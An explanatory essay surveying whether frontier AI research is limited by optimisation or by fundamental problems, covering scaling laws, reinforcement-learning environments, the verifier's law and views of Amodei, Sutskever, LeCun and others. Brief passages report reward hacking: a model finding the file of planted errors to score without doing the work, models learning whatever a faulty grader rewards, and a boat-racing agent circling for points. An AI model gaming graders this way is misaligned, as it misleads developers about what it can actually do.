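# Is frontier AI research held back by optimisation or by fundamental problems, and how fast is it moving?

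## What counts as a bottleneck in AI research

Frontier AI research aims to build AI models more capable than any that exist. A handful of companies do most of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers disagree about what limits its speed. Some say the core problems of machine learning are essentially solved and what remains is optimisation, which means more computing power, more data, better training tasks and steady tuning. Others think current methods lack something basic, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. Still others think the pace depends on computing power and the experiments it makes possible, whatever ideas researchers have.

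People on different sides often mean different things by "optimisation", "bottleneck" and "solved", so some of their disagreement is about words. Knowing how a model is made helps to identify the substantive disagreements.

### How a frontier model is made

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nearly all frontier models use a network design called the Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

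In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes an enormous quantity of text and other data, cut into short pieces called tokens. At each point it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The loss measures how badly it did. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the text. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 every time would have a loss of zero. After each batch of text, the training program works out which small change to each weight would have lowered the loss, and makes it.

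A pretrained language model can continue almost any passage of text, but it is not yet good at carrying out tasks. Laboratories use reinforcement learning to train it for that. The model attempts a task, usually many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, a known answer to a mathematics problem, or another model that judges an essay. Laboratories now build simulated workplaces and software systems, with graders attached, as training environments.

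A trained model can also use extra computation while it answers, either by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before its final answer or by making several attempts and choosing among them. Models trained to work this way are called reasoning models, and OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024. This extra computation doesn't change the model's weights. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) describes current models as frozen after training, so a model loses whatever it works out in one session unless the software around it saves a record of it.

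### The simplest scaling law

Laboratories can predict fairly well how far a larger pre-training run will lower the loss. The simplest formula for doing so is

L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training), E is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, for example, trained small models of many sizes, subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the losses, and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

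The exponent b is the rate of return on compute: a 1% increase in compute lowers the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by about b%. If b is 0.1, a round number chosen for illustration, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 2^10, or roughly a thousand, times the compute. If b is 0.05, halving it takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes five years and a millionfold increase takes ten.

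Better methods also change a or b in the formula. Lowering a has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, whatever the scale. Raising b gives an advantage that grows with the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the Transformer with an older design.

The formula predicts loss, but people buy models for their useful abilities, which are more loosely linked to loss. Even for quantities that do follow scaling laws, Genewein and colleagues consider the predictions reliable only over a limited range, and they cite cases where the simple laws break down. Believers in scaling and sceptics can accept the same curve and still disagree about whether loss is the right thing to measure.

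### Two senses of "optimisation"

In mathematics, optimisation means finding the inputs that make some quantity as small or as large as possible. Training a network is optimisation in this sense, and the procedures that adjust the weights, such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam, are called optimisers. Researchers work on improving them, but nobody in this dispute claims that AI progress comes mainly from better optimisers. In the small-scale experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the choice of optimiser changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

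The dispute is about laboratories' habit of picking a measure and improving the score with methods they already know. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 essay by the researcher Nathan Lambert, says that laboratories treat popular benchmarks (standard test sets for comparing models) as training goals rather than unseen exams. Scientific integrity rules out training on the test questions themselves, so laboratories pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to them. The leading models score between 0 and 5% when a benchmark is released, then researchers decide that it is within reach of current techniques, and scores climb. Lambert calls this hill climbing, after the procedure of always taking whichever small step leads upward. He distinguishes it from the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3 at all, or to scale up reinforcement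 learning until it produced o1.

This is one practitioner's account, and it shows that hill climbing is common but not how much of total progress it explains. It also shows why the two senses of the word are easily confused. Once a laboratory has a grader for a task, reinforcement learning can train a model to raise the score directly, so an organisational target becomes a mathematical one. Much of the disagreement depends on how far the resulting skill carries over to tasks that nobody graded.

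### Bottlenecks and fundamental problems

A bottleneck is the input whose increase would speed progress most, given the current levels of all the others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the candidates: human labour, data, and compute for three purposes (experiments, final training runs, and running the AI systems that help with research). Whether any of these is a bottleneck depends on how far the inputs are complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of another. For example, chips are a bottleneck if AI programmers must wait for them to test every idea, but not if adding more AI programmers can make up for the shortage.

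Suppose that four fifths of the work in a research project is programming, and that AI makes the programming a hundred times faster. The remaining fifth takes as long as before, so the whole project goes a little under five times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses it to argue that a huge speed-up in some parts of AI research may do little for the whole. The essay adds that bottlenecks tend to go unnoticed until they limit progress. Few people saw the importance of good reinforcement-learning environments, or of power supplies for data centres, before companies ran short of them. Researchers also disagree about what the current bottleneck is. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant saw no limit except perhaps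 data, while two thought the difficulty was validation, because AI systems can generate ideas in bulk but it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad.

A fundamental problem is an obstacle that known methods would not overcome with any feasible increase in compute, data or tuning. A severe bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips, need not be fundamental. A fundamental problem may also slow nobody down for years if laboratories can still make progress elsewhere. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a version of this point, arguing that laboratories do not need a new paradigm and will not risk chasing one while language models keep improving with scale.

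The definition is hard to apply because several descriptions of the same advance can fit the facts. Khoja and Hiscott, for example, sort advances by size into "business-as-usual" engineering, "standard breakthroughs" and "paradigm shifts", and they put reasoning models in the middle category, a step below the pre-trained Transformer. Alexander includes reasoning models in a short list of landmark discoveries, alongside the Transformer and deep learning itself. One could equally call them tuning, since reinforcement learning was decades old by 2024 and researchers already knew that models do better when they write out their steps.

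The same thing happens with problems that are still open. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model is deployed, as one of six fundamental research problems on which language models have made no progress. The others are hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Khoja and Hiscott agree that continual learning needs a breakthrough but expect one of the standard size. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who sees "lots of ideas that are very close to the ideas we have now". Interconnects considers continual learning probably feasible already and thinks the harder part is releasing a model that changes in use, which leaves no time for the normal safety training.

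The definition is incomplete without a date for "known" and a budget for "feasible". An obstacle that defeated every method known in 2023 may look like an engineering task from 2025, and the work that overcame it will seem in hindsight to have been optimisation all along. Under the scaling law above, halving the reducible loss is achievable with enough time if the exponent is 0.1. If the exponent is 0.05 and spending on compute stops growing, the same goal is practically out of reach without a new method.

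### Three readings of "the core problems are solved"

The strongest version of the claim is that present methods suffice if laboratories scale them up. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, defended something close to this in a June 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system with the breadth of human ability. According to the transcript, *OpenAI’s former Head of Research, Bob McGrew*, he expects that people looking back from 2030 or 2035 will find that the fundamental concepts were language models built on Transformers, the scaling of pre-training, and reasoning, with the handling of images and other media included throughout. The claim allows for much hard engineering, but it would be false if AGI needed one more concept as fundamental as these.

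A more modest reading accepts that ordinary inventions are still missing and denies only that the field needs a new paradigm. Khoja and Hiscott reach it using a scoring system, which Khoja helped to write, that divides the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult into ten equally weighted parts. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. Khoja and Hiscott went through the gaps one at a time and judged that business-as-usual work could probably close every one except long-term memory storage, their term for continual learning, where both models scored zero. A model that scores zero there can reach at most 90% overall, however much it improves elsewhere, and they set the bar for AGI at 95%. The scores are measurements, but their estimates of how hard each gap will be to close are judgements, and some are hopeful. The best models did only slightly better than chance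 at telling physically possible videos from impossible ones, for example, yet Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to help.

Critics of this reading think AGI will take more than an ordinary invention, though they differ over how much more. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but will not be a language model, while Gary Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else.

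The claim could also be about procedure, meaning that researchers can turn any remaining obstacle into a measurable target and then train against it. Shunyu Yao's April 2025 essay *The Second Half* comes close to this view. Yao argues that reinforcement learning has begun to generalise, so that a single recipe now works for software engineering, olympiad mathematics, creative writing and operating a computer with mouse and keyboard. If so, inventing methods is no longer the scarce skill. *The Second Half* predicts a shift "from solving problems to defining problems", with evaluation mattering more than training. One can accept this and still reject McGrew's claim, because a well-chosen target might prompt the next new concept.

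Optimisation depends on having tests that can be graded. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI declared the usual recipe for reasoning tests obsolete, because models now do too well on such tests for them to be informative. The usual tests are text-only, easy to grade, and made up of tasks that human experts can finish in a few hours and do better than models. A new test has to give up at least one of these four properties. It can give up the other three and still be easy to grade, so there are still targets to optimise for. The harder problem is measuring important abilities that no one knows how to score easily, most obviously good judgement about what to work on.

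### The answer depends on the goal

How much is left to solve depends on what the system is for. Automated coding best fits the view that the remaining work is optimisation. A computer can run a program and check the result in seconds, so developers can build as many graded tasks for reinforcement learning as they want.

Some automated AI research resembles coding in that it has a clear score, such as how fast a model runs on a given chip. *AI as Normal Technology* reports that companies already use AI agents productively for such work. But the room for improvement can be small. If a piece of low-level code already runs at 50% of the chip's theoretical speed, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, perfect optimisation can only double it. Other research has no such score. The team behind *AI as Normal Technology* gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days,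 and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents had proposed directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. This is only early evidence about the agents' judgement, because the sample was two papers and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the attempts. The result is consistent with the view of sceptics in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, who thought that self-improving systems would get stuck in local optima, solutions that no small change can improve, and would need fundamental breakthroughs to get out.

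A system that learns any job as a person does is the most demanding of these goals, and people do not always mean this by "AGI". Genewein and colleagues use the term for a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. A model might meet that standard when tested and still be unable to pick up and retain the unwritten habits of a particular workplace, as a new employee does over six months. Building a system that can learn any job is almost entirely a problem of continual learning.

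One argument is that the differences between the goals won't matter if AI research is automated first, because the automated researchers will find whatever the harder goals require. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this but do not assume it. Their model separates narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Gains in narrow capabilities could speed up further narrow gains while broad capabilities lag, for instance because data for them is scarce, or the narrow gains could eventually spill over to the broad capabilities.

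## The case that the core problems are solved and optimisation remains

McGrew believes AGI needs no further fundamental concept, and he bases this on what he remembers of 2020. OpenAI had just finished training GPT-3, and he told Sequoia Capital that the researchers who had seen it thought the next steps were fairly obvious. They would scale up pre-training to get to GPT-4, and add images and other media until a model could operate a computer. They were also beginning to experiment with giving models more computation when answering, which OpenAI developed into reasoning from 2021 onwards. McGrew calls reasoning the missing piece. A person can multiply two five-digit numbers with a scratch pad but not on the spot, and GPT-3 had no scratch pad. It also couldn't simply learn to write out its working by copying people, because most written text records only their conclusions.

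On this account, OpenAI had all the fundamental ideas behind the models of 2025 by about 2021, and McGrew expects the decade to 2035 to need no new ones either. "I think I'm right. I kind of hope I'm wrong," he added, since being wrong would be more fun. John D. Cook's *AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a short collection of such predictions on a mathematics blog, contains the obvious objection that reasoning models and tool use both arrived after GPT-4, so the field might lack them if researchers had decided then that they needed nothing else. McGrew can answer that both were already on OpenAI's list, but that answer depends on a participant's memory and covers only one team over a few years.

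McGrew does not think the remaining work is easy. The first public version of o1 could not use tools such as a search engine, while o3, released about six months later, could use them in the middle of its reasoning. The team had wanted this while it was still training o1, but it was hard to implement. He expects later steps to be less obvious and progress on reasoning to slow as laboratories use up the easy gains. He also makes an exception for a model's personality. He calls intelligence a "thin" problem because training on mathematics also improves legal reasoning. Personality is "thick" because people have to work out in detail how the model should behave, and turning their description into an appealing character is a hard research problem that has no scaling law. He therefore holds the strong reading, that present methods suffice once laboratories scale and refine them, only for intelligence.

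### Altman, Amodei and Clark

The best-known statement of this view is *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), in which OpenAI's chief executive wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". According to TIME, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Altman gave no argument for his confidence, and he admitted in the same post that there was "still so much we don't know". Two weeks later, as rumours spread that OpenAI had already built AGI, Fortune (2025) reported that he was asking enthusiasts to lower their expectations, saying the company had not done so and would not release AGI the following month.

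Altman's 2025 claim fits the strong reading, but by early 2026 he had retreated to the modest one, that ordinary inventions are still needed but a new paradigm is not. He told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI or come very close. A few days later, he called this a spiritual statement and said that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs. I don't think we need a big one" (quoted in TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*). Continual learning may be one of these breakthroughs. He named it as something models lack in another interview, according to a second-hand summary, The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*.

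Amodei has held his version of this view since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He restated it in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He thinks clever new techniques matter little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the data's quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Such objectives include predicting the next token and, in reinforcement learning, reaching a goal.

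Amodei says that reinforcement learning now scales just as pre-training did. Performance on mathematics contests and many other tasks is log-linear in the amount of training, which means roughly

score = α + β · log₁₀(training)

so that every tenfold increase in training adds the same β points. McGrew describes pre-training in the same terms. The formula suits both optimists and pessimists, because it contains no wall, but each equal step costs ten times as much as the one before.

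Log-linear gains on the trained tasks would not amount to AGI unless they carried over to other tasks. Amodei expects them to, by analogy with the early GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary texts, and getting better at those did little for its performance on other tasks. Generalisation appeared with GPT-2, which learned from a broad range of web pages. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression that nobody had taught it. He argues that reinforcement learning began with narrow mathematics contests, has moved on to code, and is now spreading to many other tasks, so generalisation should follow again. The many training environments are meant to provide breadth, and he does not think a laboratory has to cover every skill.

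Of the four, Amodei holds the strong reading most firmly, but he has two reservations. Models need trillions of tokens, while people learn from far fewer words, which he calls a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. He is also slightly less sure about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He is still "almost certain" that there is a reliable path to these, because he already sees skills carrying over from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't.

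Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most AI research is routine engineering. In his account, researchers take a system that works, scale up some part of it, see what breaks, find the engineering fix, and scale it up again. Many experiments repeat earlier ones with different settings, which software can choose. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the Transformer or mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network for each token. Clark concludes that AI systems could advance their own development even if they are fairly uncreative, though more slowly than if they had new ideas.

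Clark qualifies this view substantially. As of May 2026 he thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, and he was unsure how much of research, as distinct from engineering, it could automate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a famously original move, known as Move 37. Clark finds it mildly discouraging that no AI system had produced a more impressive insight in the ten years since. If no AI system has built its own successor without human help by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current paradigm has a "fundamental deficiency" that takes human invention to repair. He therefore supports the modest reading, and is less confident than Altman. His evidence is also mainly about how researchers spend their time. Even if 99% of the work is engineering, that engineering might have failed without the Transformer.

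### The train-and-measure loop

Clark's cycle of scaling and repair applies to whole systems. The equivalent for a single skill is a loop built around a graded task, such as having a model reconcile a company's invoices with its bank statements.

Once the developers have chosen the skill, they build an environment where the model can practise it. This contains a copy of the accounting software, several thousand invented sets of accounts with planted errors, and a program that compares the model's corrections with those errors. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says such an environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that those attempts can be scored (quoted in Willison, 2025).

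Then they train the model by reinforcement learning, which only works if some attempts score higher than others. If the model succeeds with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds one time in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 tries. If it succeeds one time in a thousand, the chance is about 6%, so in most batches of 64 every attempt will fail equally and there will be no basis for adjusting the weights. The developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve only some of the time, or a grader that gives partial credit. Labelbox, a company that sells training tasks to laboratories and sponsors Patel's podcast, advertises tools for continuously adjusting the difficulty of tasks.

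After training, the developers test the model on accounts that they kept out of the training set, and read through its failures. It may misread scanned invoices, in which case it needs more practice with images. It may lose track of long ledgers, or do arithmetic without a calculator when it should use one. It may also score well without doing the work, for example by finding the file that lists the planted errors. Clark warns that cheating is sometimes the best way to solve a badly built environment, and that training then teaches the model to cheat. The developers fix whichever fault they find, make the tasks harder, and repeat the process.

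Each of these faults has a known remedy, which is what it means to say that only optimisation remains. The loop is less useful when a fault has no known remedy, because scores stop rising and developers cannot immediately tell whether they built a poor environment, used too little compute, or ran into a fundamental problem.

### The verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a rule for which skills the loop can reach. Under this law, the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A sudoku takes many trials to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as hard to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but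 finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

He lists five properties that make a task verifiable in this sense:

1. There is an objective truth, so everyone agrees on what a good solution looks like.
2. Checking is fast and takes seconds.
3. Checking is scalable, so that many solutions can go through at once.
4. Noise is low, meaning that the score closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
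5. The reward is continuous, so that a grader can rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

Wei argues that a network learns most when these conditions hold, because training can then take many steps with a strong signal at each one. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller hexagons of a given size. A method that succeeds on only one problem would count as a failure in ordinary machine learning, but it is useful here because the problem was unsolved and needed only one good answer.

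Preparation can make some tasks easier to verify. Checking a program by reading it is tedious, but if someone writes thorough tests beforehand, a computer can check any number of attempts. An answer key does the same for a mathematics contest. Much of the work of building a training environment is this kind of preparation, which moves a task up Wei's scale before training begins.

The rule is less precise than the word "law" suggests, because nobody has measured verifiability on a scale that would give "proportional" a precise meaning. It also covers only tasks that are possible to solve, so a defender can always say that an unsolved task was impossible. Wei does offer a version that could be proved wrong. He expects AI to solve, within a few years, any solvable problem with all five properties. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed.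 But as he points out, nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and a benchmark without them would be unlikely to become popular. That record is good evidence about checkable tasks, but it can't show much about other tasks because hardly anyone built benchmarks for them.

### The argument and its weak premise

None of these people sets out the case as a formal argument, but their claims fit together as follows.

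1. Known methods keep improving performance on a graded task as laboratories add compute, data and better environments.
2. Laboratories can afford enough of these to reach the level that AGI requires.
3. Every ability that models still lack is one that laboratories can measure well enough to train for, or one that will follow from training on abilities they can measure.
4. So known methods are enough to supply the missing abilities, and what remains is optimisation.

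The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Amodei's log-linear curves and Wei's benchmarks support the first premise, at least for tasks that are easy to check. The second depends on budgets, and the log-linear formula shows how quickly those could grow. The third is the weakest, and most of the counterexamples come from the view's own supporters. Amodei gives the Mars mission, the CRISPR-like discovery and the novel. McGrew adds personality and software design that requires taste because the consequences of a choice show up much later, in how fast the system runs or how easily someone can change it.

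Better graders might rescue the premise. In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that machine checking will spread from mathematics and programming to all other knowledge work. He imagines documents arriving with a checklist on which several language models have confirmed that the facts are accurate, the logic holds, the writing is readable and the central idea is new. If models can judge such things reliably, laboratories can train on the judgements. Some of these items are much easier to check than others. A model can compare a date with a source, but deciding whether an idea is new and worth having is much closer to the judgement that the loop was supposed to instil. A slightly inaccurate grader may be good enough for sorting documents and still be dangerous as a training target, because the model being trained will learn to produce whatever the grader wrongly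 rewards.

Some abilities also take too long to score. It takes six months to see how well a new employee understands a workplace, so an environment that tested this in real time would allow only two rounds of practice a year. Developers can simulate the six months in an afternoon, but the premise then depends on how closely the simulation resembles the job.

Generalisation is the other possible way to improve models on tasks that have no grader, and Amodei openly relies on it. If training on mathematics, code and many other graded tasks also makes a model better at ungraded ones, researchers don't need a grader for tasks such as writing a novel. Patel suggested to him that his emphasis on verifiable tasks implied some doubt about this, since people become good at both kinds. Amodei replied that he could imagine a bad outcome in which models master everything verifiable and many of those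 skills transfer, but only partially. Wei expects something similar for a time, a "jagged edge" of intelligence that is much sharper on verifiable tasks. Wei therefore accepts the procedural reading, that researchers can turn an obstacle into a target and train against it, but only for obstacles they can measure.

### Why the view expects fast progress

If a laboratory lacks a thousand training environments, twice as many people can build them in about half the time, because the team working on spreadsheets does not have to wait for the team working on web browsers. Outside companies can take on part of the work, and several already sell environments for training models to use particular office programs. No one can schedule the discovery of a missing concept in the same way, and a laboratory could double its researchers and still wait ten years for the right idea.

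AI agents can take on part of it too, since building and testing an environment is largely programming. Clark cites PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent is given a small pretrained model and a test, and has to carry out the whole training process to get the model to score as high as possible on that test. In the spring of 2026 the best agents reached average scores of 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions of the same models trained by the developers' own staff. In an Anthropic experiment that Clark describes in a later lecture, *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, one person set the initial directions for a team of nine agents, which then did the research themselves. The agents beat the company's baseline on an AI safety problem, how people can supervise systems more capable than they are, but only at small scale, and the method had not carried over to a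 production model.

New techniques are another reason to expect fast progress, at least for a while. McGrew told Sequoia Capital that a pre-training run occupies a whole data centre for months, and that a substantially bigger one needs a new data centre, which takes years. A new technique starts small, and if it uses, say, 1% of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can increase that a hundredfold with the machines it already has. Under the log-linear formula, that increase is worth two steps of β. McGrew calls this unused room an overhang, and it is why he expected reasoning to improve so quickly in 2025 and the pace to drop afterwards. On his account, sustaining fast progress requires a supply of new techniques, though none has to be fundamental.

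Dividing up the work doesn't shorten every part of it. Everyone at OpenAI knew that they wanted tool use, and it still took six months. Someone also has to check what the agents produce. Clark reports that Anthropic's staff are moving into a "verification layer" above the AI systems, testing and approving work that they used to do themselves. The agents' output can grow much faster than the number of people able to judge it, unless machines take over the judging too. Edison's ratio is a poor guide to how much faster research could go, because it covers hours of effort and leaves out the wait for inspiration, which may be long. If the ratio did apply, people would do 1% of the work, and under Amdahl's law research could go up to a hundred times faster.

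## The case that fundamental problems remain

The optimists' case depends on models carrying skills over from tasks that laboratories can grade to tasks that they can't. Ilya Sutskever thinks models are bad at this, and he made his case in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever co-created AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed how well neural networks could perform when trained on graphics chips, and later co-founded OpenAI and became its chief scientist.

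In Sutskever's account, researchers tried one idea after another from about 2012 to 2020, then turned to scaling from about 2020 to 2025 because GPT-3 and the scaling laws had given them a reliable recipe. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. But the data for pre-training is finite, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. So he expects a second age of research, "just with big computers".

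Sutskever's main claim is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". They pass very hard tests, but when asked to fix a bug, they may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He says he isn't sure what causes this. He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models are like the first, only more so. This is an analogy, and further training might remove faults like the recurring bug.

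According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), Sutskever clarified within days of the interview that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. Some readers had taken the interview to mean that scaling was finished.

### The teenage driver

A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, a point that Sutskever credits to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Nobody scores each attempt. Sutskever's explanation is that the teenager has a good value function, an estimate at each moment of how well things are likely to turn out. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a single score, and it learns nothing until then. With a value function V, it can learn at every step from the quantity

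δ = r + V(next situation) − V(current situation)

where r is any reward that arrives during the step. Suppose a chess player puts her chance of winning at 60%, then loses a bishop and lowers it to 20%. With no reward yet, δ is −0.4, and she can learn from the mistake without finishing the game.

Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he doesn't think they are what's missing, because a model could learn the same things without one, more slowly. He is impressed that people's value functions stay reliable in so many unfamiliar situations, which is again a matter of generalisation.

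Sutskever concludes that people probably have a better method of learning than AI models, beyond any useful knowledge they are born with. His reason is that people learn mathematics and programming quickly and robustly, and evolution can't have prepared them for either. Driving is weaker evidence, because a teenager learning to drive has already had years of practice at seeing and moving, with eyes and limbs that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever concedes much of this, and thinks he could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five.

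The reply has force, but people invented mathematics and programming languages, presumably to suit human minds. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who now heads Convergent Research, raises a related doubt in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 report by the news site Transformer. He suggests that people may be better than AI only at learning things that matter in the human world. Human instincts about faces and social life, for instance, are little help in predicting how a protein folds. A fairer comparison would use subjects equally unfamiliar to people and AI.

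The gap between how much driving practice people and AI systems get is still hard to dismiss. The reporter for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours comes to 1,500 miles, less than a hundred-thousandth of Waymo's real-world miles. However, Waymo's figure includes every mile the system has driven, and it may have needed far fewer to become competent.

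Another possible obstacle, according to Sutskever, is that human neurons may do more computation than researchers think. If so, part of the human advantage lies in hardware and would be harder to copy. He says he has ideas about the underlying learning principle but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders can't judge them.

### LeCun and world models

LeCun objects that language models predict raw data. He thinks a system should predict how the world will change, at a level of detail that leaves out whatever doesn't matter. In a video of a tree in the wind, for example, nobody can predict where each leaf will be, and it rarely matters. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture or JEPA, first compresses each scene into a summary and then predicts the next summary. In simplified form, training minimises

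‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

where x is the present scene, y is a later one, a is any action taken in between, E is the network that writes the summaries and P is the network that predicts them. Details that E leaves out can't add to the error. The designers have to stop E from giving every scene the same summary, since that would bring the error to zero and teach the system nothing.

A system with a good model of this kind could predict the results of possible actions and compare them with its goal before acting. LeCun wants to pair it with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. Supporters think the approach could eventually handle abstract plans, such as entering a new market. They also think language models are unreliable at long tasks because they lack a good model of cause and effect. The evidence so far is much more modest. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects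 it had never seen before on command. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to extend the idea and has no plans for revenue.

Defenders of language models reply that predicting text well may require a world model anyway. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found that its internal activity represented the board. But models trained in a later study gave nearly flawless driving directions in New York even though their internal map was full of impossible routes. So learning to predict well can produce a good model of the world but doesn't guarantee one. LeCun's argument needs the stronger claim that scale can't repair the faulty maps, which neither experiment tested.

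Other companies build world models that generate what a viewer would see. Google's Genie 3 turns a text description into an interactive scene, but an AI agent can use it for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, also has a real-time video generator, and admits that worlds made this way can look flawless from above but badly flawed at street level. Oliver Cameron, who runs Odyssey, another world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". To improve as much as GPT-3 did over GPT-2, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks, so start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. World models may therefore need their own long period of scaling.

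### Sutton and learning from experience

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote "The Bitter Lesson", which holds that general methods with plenty of computation usually beat attempts to build in human ways of thinking. This doesn't amount to an endorsement of large language models, because they get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning then mainly refines how they reason with it. Sutton's tradition treats trial and error as the source of intelligence. Animals have no text to start from, so they learn by acting, seeing what happens and revising their expectations, roughly by the rule for δ above. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s, years before anyone realised that the brain's dopamine system does much the same.

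David Silver, Sutton's former student, led reinforcement-learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026 and is now testing the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised over $1 billion in April 2026, but it has no product and isn't likely to have one for some time. Silver wants superintelligence to emerge from experience and play, without imitating human data. His best evidence is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that taught itself several board games without studying human games and beat specialised programs at them, including the chess engine Stockfish.

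AlphaZero shows that one learning method can work in several domains, but it doesn't show the generalisation that Sutskever finds missing, because the program had to train afresh for each game. Board games also have fixed rules and an undisputed winner. In other tasks someone has to define success, and an agent without human background knowledge may take the definition too literally. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Learning from experience would free a model from the limits of human text, but developers would still have to find a good way to score tasks such as running a hospital.

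### Byrnes and the brain as an existence proof

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in his 2025 essay *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which language models lack. He thinks laboratories make up for its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

He starts from the fact that all people have roughly the same brain design and use it to learn whatever job they take up. They also used it to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. The plan for building a brain has to fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes. A brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't list each one's strength. Adults must therefore learn most of what they know, using a method compact enough for the genome to specify.

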